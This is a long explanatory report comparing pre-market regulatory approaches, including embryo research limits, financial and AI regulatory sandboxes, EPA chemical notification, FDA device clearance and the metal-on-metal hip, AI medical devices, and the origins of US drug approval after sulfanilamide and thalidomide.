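Since 2016 the 14-day limit has made researchers destroy embryos that they could probably have kept growing. In late 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to continue for up to 28 days. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said this could help to explain early problems in pregnancy and how congenital diseases develop, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024). Parliament would also have to change the law's wording on the primitive streak, which would otherwise still end most experiments at about day 15. The fixed limit would move to 28 days, and the HFEA would have to judge which experiments could continue past day 14, a decision that Warnock's limit has made unnecessary.

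Blackshaw and Rodger (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, reply that the Warnock committee's reasons for the limit are still valid. The primitive streak still appears at the same stage, and only scientists' abilities have changed. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her own children after IVF, also opposed an extension in the 2026 Lords debate. If Parliament moves the limit as soon as it starts to block experiments, people may reasonably doubt that a 28-day limit would last. Supporters of an extension can answer that the committee could not have known in 1984 what research in the third and fourth weeks might offer.

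Most participants in a public dialogue favoured extending or otherwise changing the limit, provided that the research was strictly regulated, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*. They had spent 15 hours on the subject, partly with scientists, so their views may differ from those of people who have never thought about it. The Nuffield Council held a larger exercise, including a summit of more than 100 people, and planned to publish its findings in autumn 2026. In early December its website still presented the rule's future as an open question. A minister had told the Lords in June that the government had no time to change the Act in the current parliamentary session.

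Parliament has substantially revised the Act only once, in 2008, and its gaps are growing. The HFEA cannot fine a clinic, so its main sanction is to suspend or remove a licence, which also disrupts patients' treatment. It has no power over companies that arrange IVF online, as patients of one, Apricity, discovered when it closed suddenly at the turn of 2025. The Act also does not cover embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells to imitate early embryos. Researchers in Britain who work on these models follow only a voluntary code. Australia treats some of them as embryos, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics says has effectively halted the work there. The Council wants Parliament to define embryo models separately, ban implanting them, and set up a regulatory sandbox where the HFEA could work out what other rules they need.

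## Regulatory sandboxes

The Nuffield Council's proposed sandbox for embryo models would borrow an idea from financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises British financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in June 2016, and more than 50 countries have since created their own. A company normally needs the FCA's authorisation before it can sell a regulated service, but a start-up may not know whether anyone wants its product or which rules apply to it. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox*, the 2015 report that proposed the scheme, described a "safe space" where businesses could test products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences.

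### How the FCA runs a trial

A company applies with a description of its product and a plan for testing it. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), a review of the first year, lists five conditions for entry:

1. The company does financial business in the UK or supports a firm that does.
2. The product is genuinely new.
3. Consumers stand to benefit from it.
4. The company needs the sandbox in order to test it.
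5. The company is ready to start.

Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, officials judge readiness by looking for clear success criteria, enough resources to run the trial, and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong.

The FCA assigns each successful applicant a case officer, who helps design the test and explains the rules. The FCA allows about four weeks for preparation, and the test usually lasts about six months, according to its *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. Most start-ups receive a restricted authorisation, which limits them to the volume of business set out in their testing plan. The FCA can also waive a rule, give a company individual guidance, or state in a letter that it will not take enforcement action.

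Every company must have a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA adds other safeguards to suit the product. It often required companies that used digital currencies to send money abroad to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. One company promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case it had to make those loans.

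At the end of the test, the company reports its results. If it went well, the company can apply to remove the restrictions and sell to everyone. If not, it can change the product or drop it. One company used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up.

In the first year, 146 companies applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those began a test. The FCA admitted companies in groups every six months until it began accepting applications all year round, as King reports in *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*.

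### Effects on the companies' funding

The most careful study of the sandbox, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020; final version in the *Review of Finance*, 2024), tested whether entry helped fintechs (companies that use new technology to provide financial services) raise money. It used records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019. By mid-2019 the FCA had accepted 118 companies in five cohorts. After removing large firms and incomplete records, the researchers had 56 left.

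The researchers mainly compared companies that had entered the sandbox with companies that would enter later. If one company entered in November 2016 and another in July 2018, the second company's fundraising between those dates gives an idea of what the first would have raised without the sandbox. They also adjusted for lasting differences between companies and for changes over time that affected all of them.

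After entering the sandbox, companies raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000 for the average deal. The chance that a company raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50% over the average of 6.1%. The revised version of the study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023), also finds that companies in the sandbox were more likely to survive and patented more.

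The figures of 15% and 50% look inconsistent, because a company that raises money 50% more often should raise about 50% more in total unless its deals get smaller. The 15% is probably less reliable. Most companies raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logs. With this many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on whether amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The researchers report similar results from methods that handle zeros better, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

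Selection bias is a bigger worry, because the FCA picks companies that look innovative and ready to launch, and investors might have backed them anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones addresses much of this problem, since the FCA eventually accepted both. The researchers found that funding had not been rising faster among companies about to enter, and that the cohorts were broadly similar. They also matched 54 sandbox companies with 158 similar ones that never entered, and found a 15.1% increase in funding.

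These checks can't rule out a coincidence of timing. A company applies when it is ready to try its product on customers, which is also when it is likely to look for investors. Companies in later cohorts and the matched companies may not have reached that stage. The matched companies resembled the entrants in age and industry, but not necessarily in readiness. A comparison with companies that the FCA narrowly rejected would be more convincing, and the FCA turned away 96 applicants in the first year alone.

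Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, when most companies were probably still testing, and the effect faded after about two years. Investors therefore seem to have responded more to the FCA's decision to admit a company than to the trial's results. The gains were larger for small, young companies, about which investors know least, and smaller for companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law and presumably needed less help from a case officer.

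### Products that changed during a trial

A company can raise more money and patent more without making its product safer. Cornelli and colleagues did not measure effects on consumers because they thought it was too early. The best evidence on the products comes from the FCA, which has an interest in the scheme's success.

About a third of the companies that tested in the first cohort significantly changed their business model before a wider launch. That was probably about six companies, since a typical cohort has 25 and three-quarters of the first one completed a test. Deloitte (2018) also found that some companies used what they learned to rethink their products. Many of these changes were probably commercial. The home-selling company, for example, tried several prices and settled on one that was better value for customers. Most companies would learn such things soon after an ordinary launch,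 but the sandbox let them learn earlier and with fewer customers.

Automated financial advice is a clearer example of a regulator's influence. The FCA was worried that the software would give people unsuitable advice, so in most of these trials it had qualified advisers check the output. In a trial of debt advice, an adviser sat with each customer and corrected the software's recommendations where necessary, and the company could use the corrections to improve the algorithm before full release. But the FCA did not publish how many errors the advisers found or how serious they were, and a cautious company might have hired advisers anyway.

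The FCA said it would use the lessons in its policymaking, but its first-year review does not identify any rule it rewrote as a result.

### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires every EU member state to set up an AI sandbox or share one with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. A year before it, only Spain had a sandbox running, and 16 of the 27 member states had not announced any plans (Marcelin, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). In June 2026, the Council of the EU announced that the deadline would move to 2 August 2027 (*Artificial Intelligence*). The change took effect on 27 July (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026), six days before the original deadline, which most countries would have missed.

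The amended AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, lets companies develop and test AI systems for a limited time under a plan agreed with the regulator. Companies remain liable for harm they do to others, but regulators cannot fine them for breaching the Act if they keep to the plan and follow official guidance in good faith. A regulator can suspend a test if it finds a significant risk that cannot be reduced. When the test ends, the regulator gives the company an exit report, which other bodies must count in the company's favour when they check whether the system complies with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office may also open its own sandbox for systems it supervises.

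Spain's sandbox received 44 applications and admitted 12 systems, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. All 12 were "high-risk", the category on which the Act places its main safety requirements, and 11 had finished when the scheme closed in June 2026. Participants received training in the rules, adapted their systems and then checked whether the systems complied. The ministry did not describe what had changed in any of the 11 systems.

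The main published result is a set of 16 guides to complying with the AI Act, which AESIA, the Spanish AI regulator, announced in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). The requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Other developers therefore have time to use the guides while their designs are still easy to change, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

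### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, launched its AI Airlock in spring 2024. The MHRA and the developers examine products in expert workshops, computer tests and hospitals to find out where rules written for conventional devices do not suit AI. In hospitals, the software runs alongside doctors, but nobody uses its output to treat patients, so the Airlock is less like a trial sale than the FCA's sandbox is.

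Forty companies applied for the pilot, five joined and four completed it, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One of the four, AutoMedica, had built a system that looks up official clinical guidelines before it answers a medical question. Its answers to 436 questions contained no invented information, while a baseline model invented information 23 times. That result is still compatible with a true rate of invention of up to about 0.7%, and the MHRA warns that such errors may be too rare to appear in testing before sale.

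Another pilot project, by the company Newton's Tree, monitored an AI tool's performance at two hospitals. At one, clinicians were relying too heavily on the tool, partly because they were tired and short of time. A sandbox should catch this kind of harm, which a test of the software alone would have missed.

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and had 51 applicants for seven places. Four of the seven products went only through workshops. The most informative of the other three was TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), about 39% of its real-world notes showed signs of going beyond its intended purpose when it ran without active safeguards, compared with 20% when the safeguards were on. A note-taking product would go beyond its purpose if, for instance, it suggested a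 diagnosis.

One of the safeguards was meant to stop users from manipulating the software with hostile instructions. It greatly reduced such manipulation in computer tests but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors were not attempting it. A regulator that had seen only the computer tests would have overestimated the safeguard's benefit, which is a good argument for trials under realistic conditions. The MHRA does not report whether the company changed the product afterwards.

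The Airlock has had less effect on the rules so far. Independent evaluators found that participants in the second phase liked the programme, and most consistently asked the MHRA to turn what it learned into clearer guidance. While the MHRA was preparing its report, the government published draft regulations that would let makers of some AI devices agree future updates with the assessor in advance. Participants had wanted this, but the MHRA had already issued principles for such agreements, so it is hard to say whether the Airlock made any difference.

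The Airlock also informed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* in September 2026. The government had not yet responded to the recommendations when they were published. The MHRA opened a third phase of the Airlock in October and a separate Airlock for mental health products in November, according to its *AI Airlock* page.

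### Utah's agreements

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that normally enforces the rule has to agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes agreements with three companies: ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers; Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions; and Doctronic, which uses AI to handle repeat prescriptions.

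ElizaChat's agreement covers the risk that its app will start providing therapy, which only licensed people may do. If this happens, the company has 30 days to fix the problem and must connect users with licensed therapists, according to TechBuzz News (2024). It must also refer severe cases to trusted adults. The office's director told Government Technology that, in return for this leniency, the state gets data from the company and learns how it handles safety.

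Conversations with therapists and companies probably influenced Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots more than results from the trial of ElizaChat's app did. The Utah Office of AI Policy had been consulting both groups since the summer of 2024, and it told legislators that year that it was already working on the wording of legislation. ElizaChat's agreement became public only that December.

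### The case against sandboxes

Critics worry most that customers in a sandbox may be using a product that has not met the usual standards. Cornelli and colleagues cite a 2018 *Financial Times* article for the view that fintech sandboxes harm consumers. The FCA can reply that it limits the number of people exposed and still requires companies to meet the conditions for authorisation. Those conditions were strict enough that many start-ups hoping to test insurance products could not qualify as insurers and had to work through an established one. In the Airlock's hospital tests, patients were not exposed to the software's decisions. The objection is stronger against Utah's scheme, which exists partly to relax rules. An app there might give a teenager something close to therapy before the company corrects it.

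The same article complained that sandboxes favour the start-ups that get in, and the evidence on funding supports this. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox application guide* tells applicants that officials cannot endorse their business, yet investors appear to treat admission as an endorsement. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2018 that a regulator who runs a sandbox may become a gatekeeper and slow innovation. Regulators can reduce the advantage of admitted start-ups by publishing what they learn, as Spain and the MHRA have done. The AI Act requires national authorities to publish annual reports or extracts from them, but an exit report stays private unless both the company and the regulator agree to release it.

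A further danger is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they supervise. A case officer spends months helping a company succeed, and the FCA treated the fact that about 90% of the companies that completed a test in the first cohort were heading for a wider launch as an indicator of success. By that measure, a sandbox that kept many bad products off the market would look like a failure. Marcelin adds that companies in the EU may choose the country with the most lenient sandbox. Utah requires a second agency to consent to each agreement, which is a useful check. Another is its use of independent experts, described in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, to verify that products do what companies claim.

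Sandboxes have influenced products early in a few cases, on a small scale. Some British fintechs changed their products before full launch, and the FCA's safeguard enabled those offering automated advice to do so. The AI schemes have found real faults, but there is little public evidence that developers redesigned anything in response. None of the schemes has a comparison group to show what developers would have done on their own.

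Sandboxes also depend on volunteers. A company that suspects a trial would expose a serious fault has good reason to stay away, unless it needs something from the regulator. The FCA attracted 146 applicants in a year largely because most start-ups could not legally trade without its authorisation, and the sandbox offered an easier way to get it. A regulator has much less to offer companies that can already sell a product without approval.

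## Notification and clearance by comparison with existing products

Notification and clearance rules are mandatory for the products they cover, unlike sandboxes, which companies can choose whether to join. In the United States, chemical makers must notify the government before they produce a new substance, and most makers of medical devices must show that their product is much like an older one.

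### Ninety days to object to a chemical

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical, how the company will make it, how much it expects to produce and who might be exposed. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, until 2016 a company could start production if EPA had not acted by the end of the review period.

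The Act required companies to hand over any test results they already had, but not to test a chemical first. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), most notices contained no test data, and only about 15% contained health or safety data. Tests can take more than a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies also had a reason not to look for problems, since they would have had to report whatever they found.

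EPA therefore had to predict toxicity from the chemical's structure. Its scientists looked for test data on similar molecules and used models to estimate how the new one would behave. They combined the results with the company's estimates of production and use. About 80% of notices went no further than this first screening.

The method works less well when there is no similar chemical to compare with, which is most likely when the chemical is really new. In 1993 EPA and the EU checked EPA's predictions against test results companies had submitted to European regulators. EPA was good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment, but not those that break down quickly. In 2001 the manufacturer PPG Industries tested EPA's models on polymers and found that they predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about the growth of algae in around a quarter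 of cases. EPA told GAO that its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, though it had only limited studies to support this.

The exposure estimates could also go out of date. After the review, a company could produce far more of the chemical or sell it for new purposes without telling EPA, unless the agency had written a "significant new use rule" for it.

### What the notices changed

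By the time of GAO's review, companies had sent EPA notices for about 32,000 new chemicals. EPA's reviews had led to some action on just over 3,500 of them, or 11%.

| Main outcomes | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew its notice | Over 1,600 |
| EPA ordered workplace controls, or tests once production reached a set level | Over 1,200 |
| EPA required a further notice before any significant new use | About 570 |
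| EPA restricted the chemical by an immediate rule | 4 |

The four immediate rules, from 1984, are a clear case of early influence. They banned adding nitrites and similar substances to metalworking fluids that contained the new chemicals, because the mixture would form a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

The withdrawals are harder to interpret. Some companies withdrew after EPA said it planned to impose controls, but EPA officials also said that companies often gave up when they were unsure of the market and did not want to pay for tests. Many chemicals fail commercially anyway. By 2005, about 20,000 of the chemicals in the notices had gone into production and roughly 12,000 had not, far more than the 1,600 that companies formally withdrew. Some of the 1,600 would probably have been dropped even without EPA's review.

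Even so, EPA achieved much more with new chemicals than with old ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of these, and had restricted only five substances or groups of substances under its main power over existing chemicals. To restrict an old chemical, EPA had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy, whereas it could impose conditions on a new one because too little was known about it. The weak power to act before sale was therefore more useful than the nominally stronger power to act afterwards, but it also gave untested old chemicals an advantage over new ones that might have been safer.

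### The 2016 reform

In June 2016 Congress changed the law so that a company can start production only after EPA has made a positive finding about the chemical's risk. This turned a notification rule into a form of approval, and EPA (2016) fairly said it had changed "the fundamental nature" of its review. It also added to the agency's work. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency had previously made a risk determination for about 20% of submissions and dropped the rest from review. Now it had to make one for all of them.

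But Congress did not require companies to submit a minimum set of test results with each notice. EPA had to reach about five times as many conclusions from much the same information, and it responded at first by restricting nearly everything. Only 10% of the chemicals it reviewed in the early period got through without an order or a new use rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*. Richard Engler, a chemist who advises companies on these rules, told a House committee that, in his professional judgement, EPA now imposes restrictions whenever it finds a hazard that is not low, even though the law tells it to consider exposure too (Engler 2025). If he is right, this is how one would expect officials to act when they must vouch for chemicals they know little about.

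The reform also slowed reviews. GAO found that EPA typically finished them within 90 days less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. In 2026 the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counted 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 were past the deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. A count of pending cases exaggerates the typical wait because slow cases stay in the queue longer, but GAO's figure avoids this bias because it covers completed reviews. EPA has begun changing its procedures to speed up decisions, particularly for chemicals made in small amounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*.

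The reform clearly had an early influence, because it delayed so many chemicals. It is much less clear that the new restrictions prevented harm, because there are no test data to show how many of the chemicals were dangerous.

### No data, no market in Europe

The EU made companies supply the data. Its REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007, has an article headed "No data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide information on its hazards. Companies must provide more information at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. REACH also covers chemicals already on sale, which companies had to register in stages by May 2018.

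Registration is still closer to notification than to approval. A company can normally start production three weeks after submitting its file unless the agency objects. At that stage the agency checks only that the file is complete. Officials examine the quality of the data later, and only for some files. A separate part of REACH requires permission to use certain very hazardous substances.

In 2003 the European Commission expected REACH registration to cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over 11 years. Evaluators later estimated that the first deadline alone, in 2010, had cost around €2.1 billion. The Commission had also suggested that REACH might bring €50 billion of health benefits over 30 years, but it got that figure by assuming a small reduction in disease, so the estimate can't show that the rule was worth the money.

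By the final deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances, and anyone can now look up much of the information online. But the legal duty to provide data did not ensure that the data was good. In 2018 the agency found that about three quarters of the files it had checked in detail lacked important safety information. The overall share was probably lower, because the agency often picks files it already suspects. The EU still raised the minimum share of files the agency must check from 5% to 20%.

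Europe's earlier rules provide some evidence on whether testing requirements keep new chemicals off the market. From 1981, companies in Europe had to test and notify new chemicals made in quantities as small as 10 kg a year, while older chemicals were exempt. By 2001 they had notified only about 2,700 new substances, whereas American companies had put roughly 20,000 into production by 2005. Part of the gap exists because the European rules exempted most polymers. The Commission nevertheless thought the burden had discouraged innovation, and REACH, which replaced these rules, was more lenient on new chemicals made in small amounts, with a threshold of one tonne a year.

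### Substantial equivalence and the metal hip

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, which pose the lowest risk, need no review before sale. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, usually go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need full premarket approval, with clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

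A company can often support a 510(k) application with laboratory tests and a description of the design. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly young companies that put the average cost of bringing a device through this route at $24 million, and through full approval at $75 million. Between 2008 and 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared about 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and fully approved about 31.

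The weakness of this method is that each device may differ slightly from the one before, so the newest can be very different from the oldest, and possibly nobody has tested either in patients. The best-known example is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball turns inside a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the comparisons back through more than five decades and 95 devices, including 52 different socket components.

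Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, so Congress had intended them to go through full approval. The 1976 law let older types of high-risk device use 510(k) temporarily, until the FDA wrote rules for each type or moved it to a lower class. In December 2012, 19 types were still using the temporary route. A manufacturer could cite a device as a predicate even after that device's maker had recalled it, as long as the FDA had not formally removed it from the market and no court had ruled against it.

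Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat operations for the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the clearance. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide that August.

The five-year figure must come from earlier versions, because a hip cleared in 2008 had no five-year record by 2010. The company's application, which Innolitics has republished, describes the 2008 product as an extension of earlier ASR systems, with cups 64 to 70 mm across. The FDA had cleared the previous version in 2005. So evidence about the design was accumulating from patients while the FDA compared the new sizes with the old ones on paper.

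It is less certain that full approval would have prevented the failures. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* points out that clinical trials for approval may be too small to reveal such faults, and hips can take years to fail. But a trial would at least have delayed sales and produced some evidence. The FDA did not order manufacturers to study metal-on-metal hips already in use until May 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). The agency required full approval for them in 2016, forty years after the original law.

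### Recalls of cleared devices

Researchers have studied recalls to find out whether the hip was typical. The systematic review describes an analysis of 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 for faults that could cause serious injury or death. 71% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k). Nearly all reviewed devices use that route, so the high share is weak evidence against it.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, took account of this by following 28,556 devices. They found that 510(k) devices made up 97% of those recalled but 99% of those that reached the market. At any given time after entering the market, a fully approved device was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as a cleared one, and 7.3 times as likely to have a Class I recall, the most serious kind. This undermines earlier claims that recall rates prove approval makes devices safer.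 It doesn't show that approval makes them worse, because approved devices are riskier to begin with and the FDA watches them more closely after sale.

Comparing cleared devices with each other is more informative. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a later Class I recall. This may be because faults pass from one design to the next, or because some kinds of device are harder to make safely.

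*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, a larger study by Everhart and colleagues, found a weaker link. Of the 35,176 cleared devices it covered, 11.4% had a Class I or Class II recall. The risk was about nine percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, but these devices made up less than 1% of the total. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. An old predicate with a long record may be a better basis for comparison than a recent one about which little is known, as was the case with the ASR XL.

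Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) places the hip implant in the second of three severity classes, so a study limited to Class I recalls would omit the most notorious failure of the 510(k) process.

### What happens when the rules are relaxed

Rogers made a better comparison, between types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class and similar types that it had left alone. When the FDA moved a type from full approval to the 510(k) class, patents and applications rose by 140% to 315% relative to the comparison groups. Reports of serious harm did not rise by a statistically significant amount. One of the types was soft contact lenses, and the change helped produce a very successful brand.

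Rogers also studied devices that moved from Class II to Class I, which removed most of the remaining requirements before sale. The number of new companies entering the market rose by 72%, the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, and reports of serious harm declined. He explains the decline by arguing that FDA clearance had given manufacturers some protection in court, and they took more care once they lost it. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies. This fits Shavell's model of liability, in which a company with few assets has less to fear from a lawsuit.

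These results use a proper comparison group and show that 510(k) affects which products reach the market. The evidence that it makes products safer is weaker. But the FDA chose well-established devices to reclassify, so Rogers's findings would not have justified easier treatment for a new kind of hip implant. He warns that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, may increase the risk.

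### The cost of being first

A company with a new kind of device usually has no suitable predicate, so it has to seek full approval or, if the device is lower-risk, use the De Novo process, in which the FDA creates a new category for it. Competitors can then cite that device as their predicate. The first company therefore pays for evidence that helps its rivals, and has a reason to present its product as a small variation on an existing one.

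Full approval has a similar problem. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company in a new category of high-risk device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer for approval than later entrants. Stern estimates that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. For drugs, by contrast, earlier research had found that the first entrant had an advantage.

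FDA approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. Some later implantable defibrillators, for example, were delayed after modifications put them in a new category, although the FDA had been reviewing defibrillators for years. The delays seem to have come mainly from uncertainty about what evidence the FDA wanted. After it published guidance, approval times fell by about 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents and 2.8 months for heart valves, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

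Companies therefore have an incentive to let someone else go first, especially if they are short of money. Small firms made up about 7% to 17% of the pioneers in device markets, compared with 36% to 55% in pharmaceuticals. Stern recommends publishing guidance sooner and meeting companies before they apply. This would help most where officials already understand the technology. When a technology is completely new, officials may have to see the first product before they can write useful guidance for the second.

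### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and 96.2% of them had come through 510(k), according to a count by the software company IntuitionLabs. Another 40 had used De Novo, and 21 had gone through full approval. The FDA says its list is not comprehensive.

Few of these products have been through a trial that measured whether patients did better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices authorised by early December 2025 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients from the start. Three devices had been evaluated for effects on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. A test on stored images may be reasonable for software that measures something on a scan, but it reveals much less about a tool that changes how doctors treat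 people. The over-reliance that Britain's AI Airlock found in one hospital is an example of what such a test can miss.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the usual share for 510(k) devices. But this share is inflated because many of the AI devices were too new to have had later recalls. An estimated 92% of devices had not been recalled five years after clearance, so AI devices do not look obviously worse than others.

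AI creates a further difficulty because developers often want to retrain a model after they start selling it. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new application. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the company intends to make, such as retraining the model to work with images from another scanner.
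2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the results an update must achieve before release.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The company can release an update without another application only if the update stays within the plan and passes the tests. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary process. A competitor claiming equivalence has to compare its device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not the updated one. This should limit the kind of drift that occurred with artificial hips.

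A change control plan makes the developer decide how it will judge an update before it has a commercial reason to accept a poor result. This could influence development early, but there is little public evidence yet on whether developers have altered or abandoned updates because of their plans. The developer must also predict what will change, which is feasible for software that looks for one disease in one kind of image but much harder for a general-purpose model that may gain abilities its developer did not plan.

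By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI or a large language model, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* by The Medical Futurist. In August the agency asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The first company to win authorisation will probably face the delay that Stern describes, unless the FDA settles its criteria beforehand.

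## Approval of drugs before sale

A company with a new drug has to show that the drug itself works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, whereas most makers of medical devices can point to a similar product already on sale. The US Congress created the drug approval system in two stages, each after a disaster.

### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. According to the FDA, the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The law did not require a toxicity test, and 105 patients died (*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*). The company's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a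 name reserved for medicines containing ethanol (The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*). A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, and public outcry over the deaths led Congress to pass it in June 1938 (FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*).

Under the new Act, a company had to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The company could normally start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, so the Act required notification but not yet approval.

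Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960, and one of her first assignments was to review thalidomide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey thought the evidence was inadequate, and each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60-day review period started again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and asked Merrell, the American company applying to sell it, for more proof of safety. Merrell's staff badgered her by phone and complained to her superiors, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. She also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had not supplied it when doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The company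 withdrew its application in March 1962.

Thalidomide is among the best-documented cases of early influence, because files record why it never went on sale as a sedative in the United States, and the outcome can be compared with that in countries where it did. But Kelsey's delay helped partly because patients elsewhere took the drug first. If every country had waited, animal tests might well have missed the danger, because rats and mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people are.

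Her refusal also did not stop Merrell from giving the drug away. The company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors in what it called clinical trials, and the doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported babies with deformities.

Senator Estes Kefauver used the news to revive a drug bill that was losing momentum, and President Kennedy signed it in October 1962. The law ended the automatic right to sell after 60 days, gave the FDA control over trials in people, and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Control over trials addressed what Merrell had done. The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative and which the FDA had kept off the market with its existing powers.

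### From animal tests to the label

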